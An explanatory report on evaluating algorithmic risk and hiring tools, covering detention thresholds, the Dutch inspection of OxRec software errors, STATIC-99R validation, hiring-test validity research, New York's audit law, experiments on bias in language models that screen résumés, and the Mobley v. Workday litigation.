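Jail harms everyone who is detained, including those who would have offended. If detention does harm a to each person, preventing an offence has benefit b, and p is the probability that the person would otherwise offend, detention is justified only when p > a/b. If a month in jail does about as much harm as an aggravated assault, it is justified only when it is practically certain to prevent one. But even in the highest risk group of a study of COMPAS, only 2.5% of defendants were rearrested for a violent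 offence within a month. A court would have to detain forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Arrest records miss some offences, but even if the true figure were four times as high, the court would still have to detain ten.

These calculations treat the welfare of defendants and victims as equally important. Many people would give defendants' welfare less weight because defendants are probably guilty of something. Stevenson and Mayson reply that this is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit that equal weight can seem unjust when a defendant has been credibly accused of threatening a particular person. A court that gives defendants less weight should say how much less, because the case for detention may depend on it.

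### Can a record justify trust without an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London has defended relying on opaque AI systems in medicine in the same way, and Juan Durán and colleagues have defended a related view of computer models in general. On this view, careful testing can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain, and demanding an explanation could mean settling for a less accurate one.

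Supporters sometimes add that people can't fully explain their own judgments either. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that institutions require reasons precisely because human judgment is opaque and prone to error. A coach who always chose runners by the colour of their sneakers would be consistent but would have no good reason. A good track record partly answers this objection by showing that a system's choices serve their purpose, but a rejected applicant still can't learn from it which fact to dispute.

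A stronger objection is that without some understanding of a system, its users can't tell when its record stops applying. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital algorithm that learned to rate patients with asthma as lower-risk. They were in fact at lower risk, because they were more likely to receive intensive care. If a hospital used the predictions to stop giving them that care, they would no longer be at lower risk.

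As with the radiotherapy model, a silent test would not reveal this danger, and a randomised trial might reveal it only after some patients had been harmed. But a doctor who saw that the algorithm treated asthma as protective would probably notice the problem immediately. Users therefore need to know enough to recognise when acting on a prediction would remove the reason it was accurate, though they don't need a full explanation.

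### Is statistical evidence the wrong kind of evidence?

Some philosophers think no track record of this kind is enough, however good. In a standard example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. Hank was one of the 100, and nothing else is known about him. The probability that he is guilty is 99%. Most people would not convict him on that basis, but they would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time.

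The threshold rule can't justify both verdicts. A court that requires more than 99% certainty should not convict on the eyewitness's word, and one that accepts 95% should convict Hank on the statistics alone. If both verdicts are right, the kind of evidence matters as well as the probability.

*Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) applies this to loans, medical examinations and child protection. Holm argues that people deserve such things because of a fact about them, such as being ill, not because that fact is probably true of them. A decision-maker should therefore have a justified belief that the fact is true of this person. Statistics about similar people can't justify that belief, so they should not be the only basis for the decision. If your phone disappears while only Jake and Barbara are in the room, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones,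 Jake is about 91% likely to be the thief. He could still fairly object that you have no evidence about him in particular.

Several theories try to explain what such evidence lacks. One is that the eyewitness would probably not have accused Hank if he had been innocent, whereas the 99% figure would be the same either way. Another is that we would look for an explanation, such as poor light or a grudge, if the eyewitness was wrong, but would have nothing to explain if Hank was the one innocent prisoner.

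Either theory would treat some AI systems differently from others. Holm counts software that detects eye disease from a photograph of the retina as purely statistical. But if the patient were healthy, the photograph would probably look different, so the software resembles the eyewitness in this respect. A forecast of reoffending is closer to the prison yard case, because an offence that hasn't happened can't have left any trace.

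The main reply is that refusing to use the better predictor means making more wrong decisions. Holm quotes Enoch and colleagues, who ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on the right kind of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate system. In the earlier comparison, where officials found 60 people with the outcome and the tool found 100, refusing to use the tool would add 40 false alarms and 40 misses.

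Holm doesn't want to abolish automated eye screening and concedes that the objection can be outweighed. Institutions that rely on statistics alone should explain why the gain is worth it. This seems right for screening, where a mistake usually leads to an unnecessary examination or a delay. The objection is much stronger for punishment, which blames a person for something they did.

### The case against predictive optimization

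Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict someone's future and then deciding what happens to that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They found at least partial evidence for each of their seven criticisms in all eight cases.

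Several of the criticisms concern problems described earlier, such as proxy outcomes and distribution shift. Another criticism is that people change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards. For example, COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree with statements that endorse violence, and they can easily guess which answer is safe. A proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life failed partly because it would have given patients less reason to look after their own kidneys. A system that predicted accurately before people had such incentives may become less accurate once they do.

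Wang and colleagues argue that giving people a real chance to challenge decisions would use up much of the money that automation saves. They conclude that systems that base decisions on predictions about people should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and that more severe consequences require stronger justification. They demand stronger justification from governments than from private firms, when people can't go elsewhere, and for decisions that impose burdens such as detention rather than offer opportunities.

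The evidence is uneven. For a life insurance score, all seven criticisms depend on studies of similar systems or on the researchers' own analysis. The researchers also chose cases with severe consequences, so the results don't show that low-stakes systems are equally flawed. They accept that a travel agency may use predictions to choose who sees its advertisements. It still makes sense for developers to bear the burden of proof, because they have the data and they profit from the system.

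Institutions also have to justify the alternatives. Wang and colleagues suggest published eligibility rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the 1,000-person example, a lottery for 200 places on a support programme would reach about 60 fewer people who need help than the tool. Rules are easier to understand and challenge, but they can be crude, and institutions often don't test whether they work. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

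### Matching the evidence to the degree of trust

An institution can use a tool without letting it decide everything. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders another test in between. If the thresholds were 20% and 70%, the people flagged in the 1,000-person example would get a further test and the unflagged would get nothing. The tool's record would then only have to justify the further test.

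An institution could apply the same idea to its reliance on a tool, and require more evidence for each greater degree of trust.

| Role of the prediction | Evidence required beforehand |
|---|---|
| Staff don't see it | A sound test on similar people elsewhere |
| Staff weigh it with other evidence | A local silent test that shows accurate percentages near the threshold |
| It stands unless someone overrules it | An impact study in which staff with the tool do better than staff without it |
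| It decides alone | A trial in which it does better than the whole procedure it would replace, including appeals |

The higher the stakes, the larger each study should be. A clinic could let software send appointment reminders after a short silent test, since an unnecessary reminder does almost no harm. A tool that helps decide who stays in custody might never have enough evidence to become the default. If the vendor replaces the model, the institution should go back to the silent test, unless a comparison of the two versions shows that the old evidence still applies.

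## What have inspections of criminal risk scores found?

Researchers usually test a risk score by applying its published formula to old case files. Inspectors can also check whether an institution's software applies the same formula. The Dutch probation service's software for OxRec, its main risk tool, did not match the published formula.

Before adopting OxRec in 2018, the service asked the tool's developers at the University of Oxford to test it on Dutch data. They used the records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012 and found that the tool greatly overestimated reoffending. They therefore lowered every prediction by the same factor and published the results in a scientific journal.

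In 2025 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the software in which probation officers fill in OxRec. Its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, describes three errors that had been in the software since 2018. Because of these errors and two missing characteristics, OxRec had never produced a correct prediction in use, although some predictions were off by so little that the difference rounded to zero. The AUC of 0.68 from the Dutch validation was for a formula that probation officers had never used.

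### Three errors in the software

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for people who have not been in prison. The service's software had swapped them, so it underestimated prisoners' risk and overestimated everyone else's.

The second error was that the software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. By itself, this error would have given them the wrong formula, but the swap happened to give them the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given this group the wrong formula.

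The third error was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending, meaning any new offence. The weight should have been 0.571, but the software used 0.512. In a Cox regression, a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w, so the software raised the rate for drug misuse by 67% when it should have raised it by 77%. A drug user whose risk should have been 35% would have received a score between 33% and 34%.

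Other problems came from how the service and the developers adapted the tool. The original OxRec also asked about migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service removed migration background because using it would have conflicted with the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination. The software instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had one. This is a reasonable way to estimate an average for a population, but it gives every individual the wrong weight.

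The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, so the tool assumes that nobody has it. An officer who knows that a man has psychosis cannot enter it, and the man's score is too low. The Inspectorate says the developers should have recalculated all the weights after removing such characteristics, because each weight depends on the others.

The service also defined eleven of the remaining thirteen characteristics differently from how the original researchers did. For example, in the Swedish data, being employed meant having at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children.

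### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The errors produced believable percentages. Officers could not see how much each answer contributed to the result, so they had no way to spot a wrong weight. They also seldom learn whether the people they assess reoffend. Their final judgments usually matched OxRec's result even though its calculations were wrong.

A second validation study could easily have missed the errors too. Researchers normally calculate the scores themselves from the published formula, so they would not notice a fault in the probation service's software. To find such a fault, they would have to compare the percentages in actual probation reports with what happened, separately for prisoners and others. Combining the two groups would hide part of the problem, because the swap made some predictions too high and others too low.

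Someone could have checked the software much more quickly by entering details of a few invented people and comparing the results with the published formula, which doesn't require waiting two years for outcomes. But the Inspectorate found too few software tests to catch the errors, no regular revalidation, and no single person or body responsible for the tool across the three organisations that make up the probation service.

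### How many risk categories were wrong?

OxRec labels a risk of general reoffending low if it is below 30%, medium from 30% and high from 50%. For violent reoffending, the medium and high labels start at 10% and 30%. To estimate how often the label was wrong, the inspectors calculated the risk for all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers twice, first as the developers had intended and then as the service's software did it.

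| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low | 75% of combinations | 58% of combinations |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations fell in the wrong category, and about two thirds of those should have been in a higher one. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less. Courts seem to rely more on the general reoffending prediction, which is the worse of the two. The inspectors found 97 published Dutch judgments that cited OxRec, and all of them cited the risk of general reoffending.

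The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), gives the share of recommendations with a wrong risk as "approximately a quarter." This is probably 21% rounded up. It could also be the share of people with at least one of two categories wrong, which must lie between 21% and 27%, but the Inspectorate does not say so. When a member of parliament asked about the quarter, the state secretary for justice replied with 21% and 6% (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Tweede Kamer, 2026).

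The 21% is the better figure, but it is a share of possible combinations, not of real people. The inspectors describe no weighting, so a rare combination seems to have counted as much as a common one. The figure also includes the effect of the two missing characteristics, so the software errors alone may have changed fewer categories. The version the inspectors treated as correct used migration background, so part of the measured error is the difference from a tool the service could not lawfully have used.

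The number of assessments with the wrong label could therefore be lower or higher than 21% of the 43,500 done each year, or about 9,100. The service could probably estimate the number much more accurately by running the correct formula on the answers it has collected since 2018, which the Inspectorate says it could have used to retrain the tool.

### The developer's reply

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, wrote in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the flawed predictions came from the way the service had built the tool into its own system, and that the developers had not been involved. This is a fair defence against the three software errors, and the Inspectorate expressly did not judge the scientific quality of the tool itself. But that defence does not cover the missing characteristics,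 because the developers chose the 30.75%, and the assumption that nobody has a severe mental illness goes back to their Dutch validation.

Fazel also denied that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying the developers had revised it for Dutch use. The revision corrected the overall level of risk, but the weights still come from Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. If having a job reduces reoffending more among Dutch people than it did among those prisoners, the revised tool will give employment too little weight.

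The last disagreement is about the size of the errors. Fazel's team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percentage point. The Inspectorate's figures for general reoffending imply an average error of about 5 points, or about 2 points if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For violent reoffending, the average error is about 1 point even without cancelling.

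Fazel's lower figure could therefore refer to violent reoffending, to an average in which errors cancel, or to a more realistic mix of people. Half the entries in a list of every possible combination have a severe mental illness, whereas Fazel says that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples do. Fazel's simulation may well be more realistic in that respect. But 3% of 43,500 assessments is still about 1,300 a year, and the error always goes in the same direction for those people.

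A small average can also hide many changes of category. Suppose 1,000 people have correct risks spread evenly between 10% and 60%, so that there are 20 people for every percentage point. The software underestimates the risk of 750 of them by 4.9 points and overestimates the risk of the other 250 by 6.2 points, which are the Inspectorate's averages for general reoffending. The average prediction is then only about 2 points too low. But two category lines, at 30% and 50%, run through this group:

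people who drop a category = 15 per point × 4.9 points × 2 lines = 147

people who rise a category = 5 per point × 6.2 points × 2 lines = 62

So 209 of the 1,000 people, or 21%, get the wrong label. How closely this matches the Inspectorate's figure depends on the spread chosen for the example. Whatever the spread, errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, but every person whom an error moves into another category is mislabeled. Even if every prediction were too low by exactly 1 point, 40 of the 1,000 would drop a category.

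If the 35% risk in the man's probation report were an underestimate of average size, the correct figure would be 40%, and his label would still be medium. But some errors exceeded 15 points, and an underestimate that large would mean he should have been rated high.

When OxRec rated a person's risk as low but the officer thought it was medium, the service's training podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was only one or two points short of medium. With typical errors of about 5 points, officers would have learned little from this check.

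### The pause and what is known about the harm

The inspectors informed the heads of the probation organisations in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), the Dutch justice ministry, announced the pause in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, its response to the inspection. It said the delay was due to the preparation needed to change how so many officers work. The ministry also mentioned "some adjustments" to the software but specified only the swap, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the error for short prison terms, which the swap had hidden.

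During the pause, officers assess the risk themselves with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the result. This avoids the software errors, but officers rarely learn the outcomes, so their judgment has hardly any track record either.

The service wants to bring OxRec back after verifying the whole software and making the other improvements. According to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register (*OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*), last changed in February 2026, the tool is "in development" and its Dutch validation is being repeated. The new validation will apply to the tool that officers use only if the researchers test the percentages the software actually produces. The ministry promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

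Nobody knows how many people the errors harmed. The Inspectorate did not study whether wrong scores changed officers' advice or judges' decisions, and the ministry says it is impossible to reconstruct what an officer would have written with a correct score. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the state secretary answered no when asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably been punished too harshly because of the scores. That answer is hardly reassuring, because nobody could demonstrate such a case if the advice cannot be reconstructed.

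The inspectors also asked whether the tool needed all its questions. OxRec uses a neighbourhood score and a person's income, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by arguing that it changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. But a question that changes the result so little probably adds little accuracy, which weakens the case for keeping it. Nobody had compared the tool's accuracy with and without these two questions. A validation study that reports one AUC for the complete tool cannot show how much a particular question adds.

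### Correct software with little local evidence

The same inspection covered the three points tables the service uses in sexual offence cases. STATIC-99R scores facts that cannot change, such as earlier convictions. STABLE-2007 scores things that can change, such as impulsiveness and loneliness, and ACUTE-2007 scores more immediate warning signs, such as access to possible victims. The developers built all three mainly on North American data. The inspectors found no programming errors in the Dutch versions, but there was much less evidence that the tools work in the Netherlands.

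| Tool | Dutch validation | Software |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec | Data from 2011–2012, AUC 0.68, percentages adjusted to Dutch outcomes | Three errors |
| STATIC-99R | Data from 1995–2002, AUC 0.74, calibration not tested | No errors found |
| STABLE-2007 | None found | No errors found |
| ACUTE-2007 | None found | No errors found |

STATIC-99R ranked the Dutch men somewhat better than OxRec ranked its Dutch population, but the men in the STATIC-99R study were in prison or a care institution. The probation service also uses STATIC-99R for suspects and for people who have not been in prison. Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* warns against extending a tool's use in this way, because a tool that is good at predicting arrests before trial may be poor at predicting them after conviction, or the other way round.

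Without a calibration test, nobody knows whether STATIC-99R's risk labels fit Dutch men. According to the developers, "low" means a risk below 7.8%, "moderate-low" 7.8% to 9.7%, "moderate-high" 9.7% to 19.6%, and "high" above 19.6%. The moderate-low category is less than 2 percentage points wide. Researchers would need to follow about 3,400 men with scores in that category to measure a reoffending rate in the middle of it precisely enough to rule out the categories on either side.

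The labels are also easy to misread. A 25% risk is "high" on STATIC-99R, but on OxRec it is "low" for general reoffending and "medium" for violence. There can be good reasons to set a lower threshold for sexual offences, but the software shows officers only the points and the label for the three tools, not a percentage. An officer used to OxRec may therefore take "high" to mean a risk of at least 50%.

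When officers use several of these tools for one man, the manuals require them to combine the results into one category. Officers start with the STATIC-99R result and move it down a level if the STABLE-2007 score is low, or up a level if it is high. They make a similar adjustment for a low or high ACUTE-2007 score. The software does not calculate the combined category, so officers may combine the scores incorrectly. Nobody has tested the combined categories on Dutch men either. Officers' final judgments matched the results of these tools 82% of the time, slightly more often than they matched OxRec.

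The ministry saw no need to pause the three tools. That is defensible because the inspectors found no sign that the scores are wrong, but they also found little Dutch evidence of their accuracy. The service could collect such evidence by following up its own cases. It uses STATIC-99R about 1,500 times a year, so if each use concerned a different man and one in ten reoffended, a single year's cases would include about 150 reoffenders. That exceeds the usual minimum of 100 for a validation study but is too few to measure the risk in each category precisely.

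## What record do hiring tools have?

Employers can watch the people they hire at work, whereas probation officers seldom learn whether their predictions came true. For about a century, industrial psychologists have compared applicants' scores with their later job performance. Most of their evidence concerns tests and interviews, and very little concerns the software that now ranks résumés.

The usual measure of a hiring tool is criterion validity, the correlation between a selection score and a later measure of performance, such as a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means high scorers do no better than low scorers, and 1 means the scores predict performance perfectly. A validity of 0.3 is useful to an employer, even though the scores then account for only 9% of the variation in performance (the square of 0.3). If half of all applicants would do well and the employer hires the higher-scoring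 half, about 60% of its hires will do well instead of 50%.

Hit rates are lower when good applicants are scarce. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would do well, and the employer hires the 200 with the highest scores. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.3 means about 66 of the hires will do well, compared with 40 if the employer had chosen at random. The employer gains a lot but still turns away the other 134 good applicants. To find 100 of the 200, as the tool in the earlier example did, a tool would need a validity of about 0.6. No single selection method reaches that in the best-known summaries of the research.

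### Correcting for the people nobody hired

Employers have performance ratings only for the people they hired, which is the problem of selective labels again. If an employer hires only high scorers, its staff have similar scores, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this restriction of range and correct for it with a formula:

corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

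Here r is the correlation between score and performance among the people hired, and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among hires. If r is 0.25 and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as those of the hires, the corrected validity is 0.36. If they are only 1.1 times as spread out, it is 0.27. The formula assumes that score and performance are related in the same way among rejected applicants as among hires, which the employer can't check from its own records.

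A second correction allows for unreliable ratings. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.6, psychologists divide the observed validity by √0.6, which raises 0.25 to 0.32. Then correcting for range, with U at 1.5, gives 0.46, nearly twice the observed correlation. The second correction removes the effect of random disagreement between supervisors but not of a prejudice they share.

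### Does validity carry over to other jobs?

Until the 1970s, most industrial psychologists thought that a test needed a new validation study for every job and employer, because results for the same test varied so much. Schmidt and Hunter (1977) argued in *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization* that most of this variation was chance error from small samples. If a test's true validity is 0.3 everywhere, studies of 70 employees will mostly produce values between 0.09 and 0.51, and more than a quarter will show no statistically significant relation.

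Schmidt and Hunter estimated how much results should vary between studies because of small samples, unreliable ratings and restriction of range, and subtracted this from the variation they saw. If these causes explained at least three quarters of the variation, Schmidt and Hunter treated the validity as general, so an employer could rely on the pooled research without doing its own study. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), they summarised 85 years of studies this way and put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51.

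Their argument was an advance, because a small local study can be worse evidence than a large body of research from elsewhere. But the rule of three quarters is lenient, because the unexplained quarter may reflect real differences between workplaces, and an employer needs to know how low the validity might be in its own.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the pooled figures were also too high. In most validation studies, researchers give a new test to current employees. The employer did not use that test to hire them, so their scores vary almost as much as applicants' would, and U is close to 1. But earlier summaries often took a much larger U from the few studies in which employers had used the test to hire, and applied it to all the others.

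The table compares the old and new estimates. The last column applies the new ones to the employer that hires 200 of 1,000 applicants.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Good workers among 200 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 78 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 76 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 69 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 67 |
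| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |

With the old estimate of 0.51, the employer would have expected a cognitive ability test to find about 88 good workers instead of 67. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules, moved to the top of the list.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that current employees are a selected group too, so failing to correct for range restriction underestimates validity. They may be partly right, since employers often hire on qualities related to test scores. More studies of current employees won't settle this, because the disagreement is about people who weren't hired.

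Even read generously, this research gives little support to a new software product, because the pooled evidence covers methods that each measure roughly the same thing in every study. A vendor whose software grades recorded interviews can't claim the validity of structured interviews unless it shows that the software's grades agree with those of trained interviewers or predict job performance.

### When may an employer borrow a validity study?

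The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American regulators issued in 1978, set conditions for using hiring tools. They apply when a method has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than another. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then either remove the impact or, in most cases, show that the method is valid.

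An employer can use somebody else's study of criterion validity only if three conditions are met. The study must meet the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly show that the method is valid. Job analyses must show that workers in the employer's job and in the job studied perform substantially the same major tasks. The study must also examine whether the method is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that is significant in the employer's labour market, if this is technically feasible. Even then, the employer can't rely on the study if its own workplace differs in other ways that are likely to affect validity.

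These conditions are stricter than Schmidt and Hunter thought necessary, and psychologists have long criticised the Guidelines as out of date for that reason. But the strictness is useful for untested software, because under the Guidelines employers cannot substitute a product's reputation, its advertising or the number of employers that use it for evidence of validity.

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation. A study normally has to find a statistically significant relation, but with enough people even a correlation of 0.05 is significant. The Guidelines therefore call for close review when a large study finds a low correlation and the method has a large adverse impact.

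The Guidelines still had practical force in mid-2026. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a law firm's newsletter written after June of that year, lists them among the rules that push employers towards routine bias audits. Federal enforcement has weakened, though workers can still sue on their own. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has also deleted its guidance on the adverse impact of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

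### What New York's audits measure

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

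These audits don't test whether the scores predict performance. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 200 places, and 200 of the applicants would be good at the job. A lottery would select about 20% of the men and 20% of the women, so its impact ratio would be close to 1, the ideal, but it would select only about 40 of the good applicants. A test with a validity of 0.3 might select 66 of them, but choose 120 men and 80 women overall, a ratio of 0.67. The Uniform Guidelines would normally require an employer with that ratio to produce evidence that the test is valid. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it would only require the employer to publish the number.

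The city also lets employers share audit data more freely than the Guidelines let them share validity studies. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, and nobody has to show that the jobs are similar. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on pooled data if it contributed its own. The tool could therefore favour men at one company and women at another while the pooled ratio stayed close to 1.

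In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' compliance by searching their websites as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

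Mills notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day each, but the city has seldom looked for them. The city department responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them and operators on the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls.

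### Language models that read résumés

Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether the models treat groups equally. Researchers give a model résumés that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex, and compare its recommendations. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias in the models they tested when the instructions were simple. When they added realistic details such as a company's name, culture and selectivity, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black candidates over white ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove the difference.

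An auditor using simplified instructions would therefore have approved a system that behaved differently in use. Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the bias by altering the models' internal representations of race and sex, but an employer that uses a model only through a vendor's website can't do that.

Applicants' use of AI can also change what a score means. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the screening model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. A validation study on résumés from before such models were common would have missed this effect.

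Vendors often answer such findings by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested that safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* by asking 528 people to choose candidates with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose candidates of the favoured race up to 90% of the time. Real recruiters have more at stake than the participants did, but those with hundreds of applications to read also have less time for each one.

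None of these three experiments compared scores with job performance. In the closest large test, which covered interviews rather than résumés, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025). Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. This is good evidence that the software collected useful information, but the experiment didn't test whether software could make the decision itself. Staying in a job for a month is also a modest standard of success.

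### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal test of hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California. Mobley is a black man over 40 with depression and anxiety. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and that every one rejected him. One rejection reportedly arrived outside business hours, less than an hour after he applied.

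In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she let him continue with claims of disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let him argue that it acted as the employers' agent because they had allegedly let its software reject applicants for them. She found his account plausible because of the number and speed of the rejections.

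The number of rejections alone can't show whether an applicant had a weak résumé or faced an unfair screening tool. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: over 356 million applications through Workday's system and over 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of 100 applications had that chance independently, the probability of 100 rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. But one person's applications are not independent, because a weak résumé or an unfair tool could affect many of them.

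In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday as a collective, or group. The standard for doing so is low. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that at this stage it only means that possible members receive notice of the case. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period concerned.

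The order also describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday told the court that the tool doesn't "assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success in a role." Judge Lin answered that someone labelled "low" could still count as having been denied a recommendation, and left the exact boundary to be decided later.

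Workday's statement may help it in court, but it leaves employers no reason to trust the labels as predictions. A "strong" label could accurately describe how well two documents match and still be unrelated to how well the person works. An employer that rejects everyone labelled "low" is treating the label as a prediction, though Workday says it isn't one.

In an order filed on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request to see Workday's internal bias tests of Candidate Skills Match. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she refused because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, therefore protected the data. According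 to Houston Harbaugh, it also covered the test code and the results.

The plaintiffs argued that Workday gave up this protection by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had only mentioned that the tests existed and had not used them to defend itself in the case. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, but ordered it to produce federal filings about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. On 24 June Judge Lin left the order in place.

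Workday can therefore keep the results secret, but it would risk losing the protection if it cited them as proof that its tools are fair. Houston Harbaugh recommends that other companies have lawyers design such tests from the start. If they follow this advice, they may do more bias testing without adding to the public record. Even with the results, the plaintiffs would not have learned whether the tools predict job performance, because the tests were about bias.

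On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and that under this law it can be liable for its own part in hiring even if its customers are not. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software could infer illness from signs such as medical leave. But she rejected two additions the plaintiffs had made without permission, dismissing a claim of bias against Asian Americans and striking out the theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own applicants.

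In September 2026 the plaintiffs suing Workday asked the court to certify class actions, which would let them represent everyone affected without each person having to join. They say Workday's hiring tools disadvantage black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, partly because Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces. Workday denies this and says the tools evaluate qualifications.

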